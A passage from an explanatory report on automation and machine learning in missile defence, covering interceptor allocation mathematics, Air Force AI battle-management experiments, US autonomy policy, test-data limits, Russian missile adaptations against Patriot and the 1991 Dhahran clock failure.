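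Dynamic programming handles this by working backwards from the end of an attack and calculating the value of every possible stock of interceptors at each stage. Ten launchers that can each hold up to 16 interceptors have 17¹⁰ possible combinations of stock levels, about two trillion, without counting the variations in incoming missiles. Approximate dynamic programming instead uses a formula to estimate the value of a situation from a few features, such as how many interceptors remain in each area. The software adjusts the formula over many simulated attacks. Davis and colleagues applied this method to interceptor fire control in 2017.

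In reinforcement learning, a closely related method, a program tries out assignments in simulated raids, is scored on the damage it prevents, and learns to favour the choices that score better. Both methods do most of their computing before the raid, so they can assign interceptors quickly during it. But how many interceptors they learn to save depends on how the simulated enemy behaves. If that enemy usually sends a second wave, the software will hold interceptors back even against a real enemy that has already fired all its missiles.

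### Firing, looking and firing again

A crew with enough time can fire one interceptor, check the result and fire again only if the first one missed. Military researchers call this shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, firing two at once at each of 100 missiles uses 200 interceptors and lets about 4 missiles through. Shoot-look-shoot lets about the same number through but uses about 120 interceptors, because only about 20 missiles need a second shot.

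In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, a 2025 paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Atkinson and Kress worked out how best to divide shots into salvos. If each interceptor has a probability p of destroying the missile and the crew will fire at most N, the missile gets through with probability (1 − p)ᴺ however the crew groups them. The grouping affects only the average number of interceptors used. They proved that the crew should use every available chance to check whether the missile has been destroyed before firing again, and that no salvo should be smaller than the one before it. The larger salvos should come last because the crew will often not need to fire them.

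The table applies their formulas to a limit of four interceptors per missile.

| Firing sequence | Average used if p = 0.7 | Average used if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four at once | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One, then three | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| One, one, then two | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| Missiles that get through | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Most of the saving comes from the first damage check. Atkinson and Kress therefore suggest that a defender should invest in the radars and command systems needed for one check, but that more checks may not be worth the money.

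When the defender is sure to run out of interceptors, the best tactic changes to firing only one at a time at each missile, because two hits on the same missile waste an interceptor. With 100 interceptors, a hit probability of 0.8 and 200 incoming missiles, single shots destroy an average of 80 missiles. Firing in pairs engages only 50 missiles and destroys an average of 48. Commanders may find single shots hard to accept, because a fifth of the missiles they engage get through.

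Attackers can also give the defender fewer looks by firing from closer range. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can launch an average of 18 missiles from far away, which gives the defender three chances to fire, or 12 from nearby, which gives only one. The closer launch was often better for the attacker because the defender had to fire every interceptor at once.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. The model treats all missiles as alike and has them arrive one at a time, so it involves no threat ranking. It also assumes the crew always knows whether an interceptor has destroyed its target. If crews wrongly declare 10 percent of surviving missiles destroyed, the share that gets through in the two-shot example rises from 4 to 5.6 percent. Most of the paper's calculations also concern small attacks, with 10 to 20 missiles against 100 interceptors. That is a much easier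 situation than the Emirates faced on 28 February 2026, when they reported 137 ballistic missiles in a day.

### Saving interceptors

According to Atkinson and Kress, interceptors cost between $2 million and $10 million each. Firing two at each of the 137 missiles would take 274 interceptors. Shoot-look-shoot, in which crews fire a second interceptor only if the first misses, would take about 164 if the crews had time, saving between $220 million and $1.1 billion. The Emirates have not said how many interceptors they fired, and many of the missiles were launched from so close that there may have been no time for a second shot.

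Factories cannot replace interceptors during a raid, so money is only part of the difficulty. In 2026 the news site Defense One reported that, according to experts, the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China. New defences also depend on new funding. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports an appeal for funding from the head of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The shield's estimated cost rose to $185 billion in March 2026, according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026).

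Jamming and lasers can save interceptors too. Atkinson and Kress treat both as unlimited, but a laser has to stay on one target for several seconds before moving to the next. If it needs five seconds per drone and a group of drones is in range for one minute, it can destroy at most 12, so in a larger group the software still has to choose which 12 to target.

Israel's Iron Dome, used against short-range rockets since 2011, saves interceptors in a simpler way. It tracks each rocket and predicts where it will land. The battery fires if the rocket is heading for an area Israel has decided to protect, and lets it fall if it is heading for open ground or the sea. In the formula's terms, the loss from a hit on open ground is too low to justify using an interceptor.

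This is probably the best-known example of automated threat ranking in combat. It works because a short-range rocket coasts for most of its flight and cannot turn, so its impact point is easy to predict. The same rule would be dangerous in the first minute of a 1,600-kilometre flight, when the predicted impact point may be wrong by 32 kilometres.

A learned model could improve predictions of where rockets will land, but somebody would still have to decide where a protected area ends. If the software expects a rocket to land one kilometre outside a town, with a typical error of 500 metres in the direction of the town, the rocket has about a 2 percent chance of reaching the town. Extending the protected area by a kilometre would cover that risk but use more interceptors, and people living outside the new boundary would still have no protection from the battery.

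Iron Dome fires only at rockets it predicts will hit protected areas, which affects how to read its success rate. If the software predicts that 30 of 100 rockets will hit protected areas and the battery destroys 27 of them, it has stopped 90 percent of the rockets it fired at, but only 27 percent of all the rockets. Both figures are correct, and the first is the fairer measure of the interceptors. Neither shows whether the software was right to ignore the other 70 rockets, so investigators have to check where those fell.

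### Errors that more interceptors cannot fix

The formula assumes that each interceptor has a separate chance of hitting, but all of them rely on the same track. If the software has swapped the labels of a warhead and an empty rocket stage, every interceptor will go to the wrong object. When the track is correct with probability q, the chance of destroying the warhead is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The table uses p = 0.8 and compares a track that is always correct with one that is correct 90 percent of the time.

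| Interceptors | Track always correct | Track correct 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.899 |

No number of interceptors can raise the last column above 0.9. Improving the track from 90 to 95 percent correct gives 0.912 with two interceptors, more than an unlimited number could achieve with the poorer track. Beyond the second shot, better discrimination therefore helps more than a larger stock, and improving it is how machine learning could help a battery most. The crew could also guide the second interceptor with a different radar, if that radar is unlikely to make the same mistake.

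Suppose ten warheads are coming and the crew fires two interceptors at each. If every track is correct, the crew has a 66 percent chance of stopping all ten. If each track has a separate 10 percent chance of being wrong, that chance falls to 23 percent. A new type of decoy might instead fool the software about all ten warheads at once. If this happened in one raid out of ten, the interceptors would miss every warhead in that raid, but the average number destroyed over many raids would be the same as with separate errors. A defender who looked only at the average would not notice the risk of missing all ten.

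Poor discrimination also wastes interceptors. In the earlier raid with ten warheads and 190 decoys, firing twice at each flagged object would use an average of 57 interceptors, 38 of them on decoys.

### What the Air Force's experiments found

The US Air Force has tested machine-made plans in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools in about two weeks, and military staff then try them in simulated battles. The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, came closest to weapon assignment. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target.

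The tools took less than ten seconds to generate options and produced 30 times as many as people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force said that the software was about as accurate as people. It also said that in one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

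Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He said some of the tools' plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans and make the decision.

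Checking 6,000 solutions would take far longer than generating them. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 33 hours. A crew in a raid needs one or two good plans and a quick way to find their weak points, and hundreds of extra options could slow the crew down.

DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes the third experiment, in September 2025, in which tools from six companies and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on wider battle plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were usable. The tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were usable.

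That comparison is between the best machine and ordinary human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added several reservations. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, including some outside their training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

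Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that making such plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. The result is good evidence that software can apply a large set of clean, unfamiliar data faster than people can, but much weaker evidence about a missile crew doing a familiar job with poor data. The tasks in the experiment also allowed minutes of planning, not seconds.

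*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-on experiment in May 2026, though the Air Force was still analysing the data. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later two-week event in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Its organisers stressed how easily they could connect tools from rival companies, which is useful for buying software but does not show that the software makes better decisions.

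Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, expects the tools to help battle managers consider more options, but not to replace the managers. She predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together would outperform either alone. A fair test for missile defence would run the same simulated raids with crews alone, software alone and both together, and compare the damage and the number of interceptors used.

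### Who approves the shot

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A Patriot battery in fully automatic mode fits that definition, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

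Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision and co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It requires designs that allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

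The 2023 version exempts supervised systems from that senior review if they protect an occupied base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, which the directive calls time-critical or saturation attacks. The targets must be objects, not people. A Patriot battery defending an air base against a missile raid fits this description well. Interceptors in orbit that defend a whole country do not obviously count as local defence, so Golden Dome may need the full review.

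These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how a faster process would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and warned that people routinely confuse supervised systems with other kinds of autonomous weapon.

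Congress has been drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's version is more detailed than the House's, which leaves more to the Pentagon, and that it is uncertain whether the new rules will pass Congress.

The military's targeting doctrine has also moved towards automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the doctrine only if the doctrine describes future systems that the official was not talking about.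 The doctrine covers targeting in general, so it does not settle what a missile-defence crew may do.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the Army's space and missile defence command, said he wanted a system to identify a threat and automatically select the right interceptor. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He also wanted more sensors, intelligence and people, which he considered more important than autonomy alone.

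General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as the threat accelerates, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, has called for a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

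A crew runs short of time mainly because it has so many decisions to make, although milliseconds do matter for some calculations. With one minute to approve shots at 100 missiles, it has 0.6 seconds for each. It could instead approve one plan for the whole raid and spend most of the minute on the few tracks that might be friendly aircraft. Space-based interceptors leave less time for this because they have to reach a missile while its motor is still burning.

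### The case for and against automatic fire

The delay caused by waiting for approval is a strong argument for supervised automatic fire. A crew that has to wait may no longer have time to check the result of one shot before firing the next. In the earlier example, that would mean using 80 more interceptors against 100 missiles, leaving fewer for any later wave. Failing to fire can also kill people. In January 2024 a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that the defenders fired no interceptor.

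The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range, already detects incoming objects and fires at them without human approval. Defense One points out that this is safer for a ship in open water than for a battery on land, where there are more bystanders.

The law of armed conflict does not seem to rule out automatic defence against missiles. It requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A missile in flight is a military target with nobody on board, and destroying it usually protects civilians, although debris can hurt people below. Commanders can assess the danger from debris before a raid and decide where to allow automatic fire.

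The strongest objection to firing without human approval is that the object may not be a missile. As the Tornado case showed, human approval does not always prevent such mistakes, but without it nobody has the chance to catch them. In the earlier example with 20,000 friendly flights, a fully automatic battery with no other safeguard would fire at all four mislabelled aircraft, while a crew that caught half of the errors would fire at two.

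That danger varies with the type of target. No ordinary aircraft flies 100 kilometres above the ground, so a commander could reasonably allow automatic fire at objects that radars have tracked coming down from space, with exceptions for returning spacecraft. The Tornado was below 18,000 feet, so this rule would have protected it from automatic fire. But the rule would also have prevented automatic fire at a real anti-radiation missile, so the Patriot crew would still have needed another way to defend itself. Cruise missiles and drones fly where aircraft fly, so the case for human approval is much stronger for them. Missiles that are still climbing are also hard to identify, because an ordinary satellite launch can look similar at first.

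Critics also worry about responsibility. An operator with 0.6 seconds per shot cannot realistically supervise each one, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for a mistake. Responsibility would have to lie with the commander who switched on the automatic mode and the officials who approved its settings. They can accept that responsibility only if they know what the system will do, which requires measured error rates and a written list of the conditions under which it may fire.

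Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated enough to justify more automation. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a warning within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance. Written rules are a sensible answer, but warnings are a limited comparison for interceptor launches because a false engagement can kill an aircrew, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

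They also warn that an enemy could learn what triggers the automatic mode. If the battery switches to that mode at 50 tracks, an attacker could send 50 cheap decoys to make it fire without approval and use up its interceptors before the real missiles arrive. A commander could limit this by requiring a person's approval after the battery has fired a fixed number of interceptors, say 20.

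## Why good test results may not hold in a real raid

Commanders who allow automatic fire have to rely on error rates measured before the raid. Those rates apply to the missiles, sensors and working conditions in the tests. The enemy can change its missiles or destroy a radar, and the defenders may use a system in a way that nobody tested.

### Where the data come from

Developers train and test their models on simulations, flight tests and recordings of real raids. Simulations probably supply most of the examples, because a computer can generate thousands of raids overnight. But a model can learn a simulation's mistakes. If every simulated decoy cools at the same rate, for instance, a neural network may learn to recognise decoys by that rate, score perfectly on simulated raids, and then fail on real decoys that cool differently.

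The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) uses interceptors in Alaska and California to defend the United States against small numbers of intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that simulations of GMD have routinely used optimistic models of its performance. The Missile Defense Agency also wrote its own models of the threat, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. The study revises one from 2022, and some of its findings on testing date from 2021 or earlier.

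Flight tests use real missiles and sensors, but there are few of them. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system has had 20 intercept tests since 1999, at $200 million to $300 million each, and the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. None of the 20 tests involved several targets at once. The Missile Defense Agency also uses these tests to show adversaries that the system works, so it has little incentive to make them harder.

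Recordings of real raids show the enemy's actual missiles, but only the types it has used so far, and only as detected by the sensors working at the time. Most of these recordings are also secret. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV* that Ukraine first gave its partners real combat data to train AI models in March 2026, but those data were for unmanned systems. A missile-warning model would need recordings from radars and satellites.

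A model can do well on all three kinds of data and still fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Suppose every warhead in the training data spins steadily and every empty rocket stage tumbles. A classifier will learn that tumbling objects are empty stages, which is correct for those data. But a warhead is likely to tumble unless its designers stabilise it by spinning it. If the enemy launches unstabilised warheads, the classifier will label them as empty stages with high confidence, even though its score on the old test data is still perfect. The American Physical Society notes that there is no public information on whether any GMD test has included a tumbling warhead.

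### What a perfect test score proves

If a tool makes no errors on 150 independent tracks, its true error rate could still be about 2 percent. A tool with that error rate would have a 0.98¹⁵⁰ chance of making no errors, which is just under 5 percent. Evaluators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 2 percent, but a 2 percent rate would mean an average of four mislabelled missiles in a raid of 200. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of tracks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

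| Independent tracks tested without error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors in a raid of 200 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

One error in the 150 tracks would raise the limit to 3.1 percent, or about six missiles in 200.

Tracks from the same raid are not independent, because they share sensors, weather and missile types. A tool that copes with one of them will probably cope with the rest. Statisticians often correct for this with the formula

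effective number of tracks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of tracks, m is the number in each raid, and ρ measures how similar results are within a raid, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The next table applies this rough correction to 150 error-free tracks from ten raids of 15.

| ρ | Effective number of tracks | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in a raid of 200 at that rate |
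|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 88 | 3.3% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 7.3% | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 52 |

If all 150 tracks came from a single raid and ρ were 0.2, they would be worth only about five independent tracks.

In Ukraine, interceptions in the same attack have also tended to succeed or fail together. *Iskander*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, counts 50 attacks with Iskander and similar ballistic missiles between June and September 2025. Ukraine intercepted 67 of the 179 missiles, or 37 percent, but none in 36 of the 50 attacks, or 72 percent. If each missile had an independent 37 percent chance of being intercepted, we would expect no interceptions in 63 percent of single-missile attacks, and in a smaller share of attacks with more missiles. These attacks averaged between three and four missiles. One reason the results clustered is that some targets had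 no Patriot battery nearby, so every missile in those attacks got through.

The sample-size calculation also applies only to the conditions tested. If none of the 150 tracks came from a tumbling warhead, a perfect score gives no information about performance on tumbling warheads, and adding more tracks of the same kinds would not change that.

### When the enemy changes its missiles

On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times, citing Ukrainian and Western officials, reported that Russia had modified its Iskander-M and Kinzhal ballistic missiles to evade Patriot (summarised in The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses*, 2025). The missiles now leave their expected path near the target by diving steeply or manoeuvring. According to Tyshchenko's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025), the Financial Times found that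 Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. The Ukrainian outlet prm.ua traces those figures to Ukrainian Air Force data and a tally by a research centre in London.

Officials described the change in flight paths before the newspaper did. In August, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported in the *Special IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2025) that Ukraine had struggled to use Patriot consistently because Russian missiles could now change trajectory and manoeuvre. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, but shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles on 9 July. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, had given a similar explanation in May. Roaten reports in *Ukraine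 works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* that Ukraine's defence attaché, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, confirmed in November that interceptions had fallen because of the new trajectories.

The manoeuvres matter because Patriot's software has to calculate where the interceptor and the missile will meet. A missile that accelerates sideways at five times the acceleration of gravity for two seconds ends up about 100 metres from its predicted position (½ × 49 × 2²). The interceptor can steer too, but some Patriot interceptors have to hit the missile directly, and the last correction may come too late. RUSI adds that a steeper, faster dive would let the missile turn harder, because the force available for turning rises with the square of its speed.

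The drop from 37 to 6 percent is a poor measure of how much the new flight paths achieved, because the summer was unusual. RUSI's counts over longer periods show this, though they cover a slightly different set of missiles.

| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

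RUSI thinks a steeper trajectory and better decoys are plausible explanations and larger salvos an unlikely one, but it draws no firm conclusion. It also notes that Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles hit places that none of them protected. Ihnat gave another reason in October, saying that missiles now approach from several directions and a single radar cannot detect them all.

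The interception rate later recovered. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation put it at 40 percent in January 2026 and 30 percent in February, and Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* put it back at 40 percent in June. Even in January, there was a night when Ukraine reported downing only two of 18 ballistic missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week*. Patriot's manufacturers had been working with Ukraine on an update since at least November, but these figures cannot show whether it helped, partly because the supply of interceptors also affects the rate.

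The reports are therefore right that Russia changed its missiles' flight paths, and American and Ukrainian officials agree that this made interception harder, though how much harder is still unclear. Adaptation does not always work. Russia has upgraded the Kh-101 four times, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims in *russia modified Kh-101 missiles four times to strengthen its aerial terror campaign* that Ukraine has still intercepted about 88 percent of Kh-101 and related cruise missiles in 2026. The ministry has an interest in making its defences look good, but independent tallies also show the much higher rate for cruise missiles.

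Decoys are a cheaper way to present a classifier with something new. Engineers can train a model on decoys that copy a warhead's appearance. The American Physical Society describes a harder problem, in which the attacker disguises the warhead itself by putting it inside a balloon, or by varying the shapes and coatings of all the objects so that no two look alike. The classifier then has to find a warhead that looks like nothing in its training data. US intelligence judged in 1999 that countries new to intercontinental missiles would probably have developed such countermeasures by the time they flight-tested the missiles. The society's study concludes that GMD still cannot reliably tell warheads from decoys.

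That conclusion applies to interception in space. Patriot intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys such as balloons do not work, so they do not explain the Ukrainian figures. The Iskander carries six decoys of another kind. RUSI suggests that new software might help these decoys deceive the radar in a Patriot interceptor, but found no concrete evidence that it does.

### When radars are lost

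General Stephen Whiting said that key radars were hit during the 2026 war with Iran (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*). The American Physical Society had warned that an attacker could attack forward radars within reach of its shorter-range missiles, and that GMD relies on a few large radars with little backup.

Losing a radar can make alerts much less reliable. In the earlier raid with ten warheads and 190 decoys, an object that both sensors flagged had an 83 percent chance of being a warhead. If one sensor is destroyed, an object that the remaining sensor flags has a 33 percent chance. Tracks also become less accurate when detections stop. With a typical speed error of 20 metres per second, one minute without a detection adds about 1.2 kilometres to the position error. The software then has to search a larger area for the next detection,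 and in a raid that area may contain several other missiles.

A learned model may also misread missing measurements if both radars were working throughout its training. Software often records a missing measurement as zero, which the model could treat as a very faint echo from a small object. Developers can reduce this risk by switching off sensors at random during training. But ten sensors that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, and testing 150 tracks in each would take more than 150,000 tracks. Testers therefore have to concentrate on the most likely combinations, and an attacker has good reason to cause one they skipped.

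A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could disrupt radars without hitting them. Defense Department research from 1963 found average tracking errors of four kilometres even with ionised gas far thinner than such an explosion would create. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in space decades ago, so developers can only simulate the effect on modern sensors.

### The clock error at Dhahran

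On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's designers built it to move around Europe, run for only a few hours at each site, and defend against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

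The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer stored it in 24 binary digits, which made each tenth of a second too short by about one ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to about a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

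| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error | Shift in the area the radar searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.028 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Evaluators who tested it against 150 Scuds in its first hour would have found nothing wrong, because the error in where the radar looked for the missile was still only a few metres. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

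The Army had some warning. US commanders did not use their portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, and on 11 February the Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other units did not run their batteries that long, and never calculated how long the system could run before it failed. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

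The correction arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Patriot software did not use machine learning, and engineers could find the faulty calculation by reading the code. A learned model's errors would be harder to trace, because its rules are spread across thousands or millions of numbers.

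### What developers and commanders can do

Developers can design a model to report more uncertainty when an input is unlike its training data. One method is to train several neural networks separately and compare their answers. If five networks give an object warhead probabilities between 0.85 and 0.92, the object probably resembles the training data. If the answers range from 0.2 to 0.9, the tool can show that range and flag the object for a person to judge. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the example of the tumbling warhead, all five would have learned that tumbling means an empty stage, so they would all give the same wrong answer. And if the enemy uses an entirely new missile, the tool may mark every track as uncertain just when the crew has the least time to check them.

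A safer way to gather evidence is to run the tool silently beside a crew. The software processes the live data and records its answers, but nobody sees them until investigators have worked out what each object was, so its mistakes harm nobody. During the 2026 war, the Emirates faced an average of about nine ballistic missiles a day after the first attacks, so a silent trial there would have reached 150 tracks in about 17 days. Most of those missiles were probably of the same few types, so the tracks would have amounted to fewer than 150 independent tests. In peacetime, a trial would mostly collect test launches and false alarms. A silent trial also cannot show how operators would respond to the tool's answers.

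Developers can test every new version on the same recorded raids. They can also remove one radar's detections or speed up the clock to test the software under a heavier load. But if they keep adjusting a model until it does well on a recording, that recording is no longer a fair test, so an outside body should keep some recordings from them. The missiles in a recording also follow their old paths, while a real enemy would respond to the defence. Before a raid, commanders also have to decide to collect the data, as the unused recorders of 1991 show.

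Outside testers can try things that the developers would not. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended in 2010 that outside laboratories and academics get full access to missile-defence programmes and challenge them with teams playing the enemy. Such a team could build decoys without describing them to the developers, but it can still test only the surprises it thinks of.

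The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, has focused on the quality of simulations. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* (Sherman, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the office's director warned of gaps in the tools for assessing new interceptors and said that the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep pace with enemy missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures. The problem remained a year later, when the findings published with DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) listed the need for an adequate, accredited set of simulations with "well understood and documented limitations". DOT&E explains that safety, security, cost and logistics restrict live tests, so simulations have to fill the gap and must themselves be rigorously checked.

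DOT&E also credits the Missile Defense Agency with some progress. A new radar in Alaska tracked a ballistic missile and the objects around it, then passed the data to the command system. Regional defences also kept operating through the twelve-day war of 2025. These results are useful, but they don't measure how often the software mislabels objects in a raid.

The test office has also lost staff. Legis1, which covers Congress, reports that GAO published a study of this on 30 June 2026. Employees feared that the office, with fewer people and less expertise, might let weapons reach troops with unresolved limitations. DIU requires bidders for the Synthesis Engine to document their training and test data, but this will do little good if nobody has time to check the documentation.

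Retraining between raids lets a model learn the enemy's latest changes, but it can also make the model worse at recognising older missiles, so developers need to replay earlier raids after each update. The updated model is strictly a new one, so the old model's 150 correct tracks are weaker evidence of how it will perform. An enemy that alters its missiles every few weeks could therefore keep the defenders short of test data. Waiting for a full new round of tests is also risky. In 1991 the Patriot office needed five days to turn the Israeli data into a correction, but delivery to Dhahran took another ten. Commanders should decide before a war how much testing an urgent update needs, and how crews will work until it arrives.

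### Whether people would cope better

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that human crews face the same new missiles and broken radars. At Dhahran, people made the wrong assumption about how long batteries would run and sent out a warning without a number. Evidence that software does worse in unfamiliar conditions therefore doesn't show that a crew would do better. The next table gives invented accuracy figures for software and crews.

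| | Familiar raids | Unfamiliar raids |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 97% | 80% |
| Crew | 88% | 84% |

In unfamiliar raids, the tool's accuracy falls by 17 percentage points and the crew's by only four. The tool still makes fewer errors overall unless more than 69 percent of the objects come from such raids. A commander who could recognise an unfamiliar raid early would do best to use the tool until that point and then switch to the crew.

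Evaluators could measure these figures fairly only by giving the tool and the crews the same sensor data and time limits, in raids that neither had seen before. People who did not build the tool should choose the surprises, including altered flight paths, disguised warheads and missing radars. Evaluators should count missed warheads and false alarms separately, for both familiar and unfamiliar raids. They would need about 1,450 independent tracks for the tool and as many for the crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 80 and 84 percent, though fewer might do if both judged the same tracks. Running the tool in real raids with its answers hidden from the crew would add evidence at little extra cost, because investigators could compare those answers with what the crew reported at the time.

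The study should also include many crews and several sites. Batteries with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same raid, as every Patriot battery with the faulty clock calculation could have done in 1991. Crews' mistakes will probably vary more, unless they have all had the same training. Evaluators would miss that difference if they tested one battery at a time.

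## What experienced crews contribute, and where they fail

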